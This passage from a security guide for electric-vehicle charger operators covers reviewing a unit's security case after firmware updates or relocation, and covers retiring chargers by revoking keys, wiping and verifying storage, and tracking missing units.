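Ordinary updates can also make it necessary to review the security case again. Bieri's team found a remote-login service on the newer Alpine model that the previous year's firmware hadn't exposed. A firmware update could open such a service on a charger without anyone noticing. After each update, the operator should list the services that accept connections on a test charger and compare them with the old list, which takes a few minutes.

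A change of location is easy to overlook because the charger itself stays the same. If the operator moves a unit from a supermarket to a ferry terminal that handles military transport, its parking camera becomes interesting to a foreign intelligence service. At a shop where the chargers share a network with the tills, someone who opens the cabinet could reach payment data. Next to a school, the claim about the open cabinet needs to be reviewed because young children may find the door open.

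Even if none of this happens, the case should expire, perhaps after a year. New attack methods will appear without anyone connected with the charger announcing them, and a clean test result from two years ago is little evidence that the charger can resist them.

### Retiring a device

The operator may not be able to close a reopened case if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates and a new flaw affects the claim about injury. The remaining choices are then to isolate the charger, replace its main computer or retire it.

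To retire a unit, the operator should first collect the billing records and logs that the law requires it to keep. Working from the platform, it then revokes the unit's key, cancels its certificates and mobile contract, and removes it from apps and maps so that drivers don't arrive at a machine that no longer works. After that, an electrician disconnects the supply, and the payment company takes back or destroys the card reader.

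The next step is to wipe the storage and check that the wipe worked. On one unit in each batch, a technician should remove the storage chip and try to read it, as a buyer of second-hand equipment would. A charger with a dead main board can't wipe itself, so the operator has to shred its storage. The same applies to boards replaced during the charger's working life, which tend to sit in a van or go back to a supplier without anyone treating them as retired devices.

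Finally, the operator should compare the serial numbers of the chargers it installed with those it can still account for. If 12 of 5,000 chargers are missing, it should revoke their keys and assume that someone has taken one apart.
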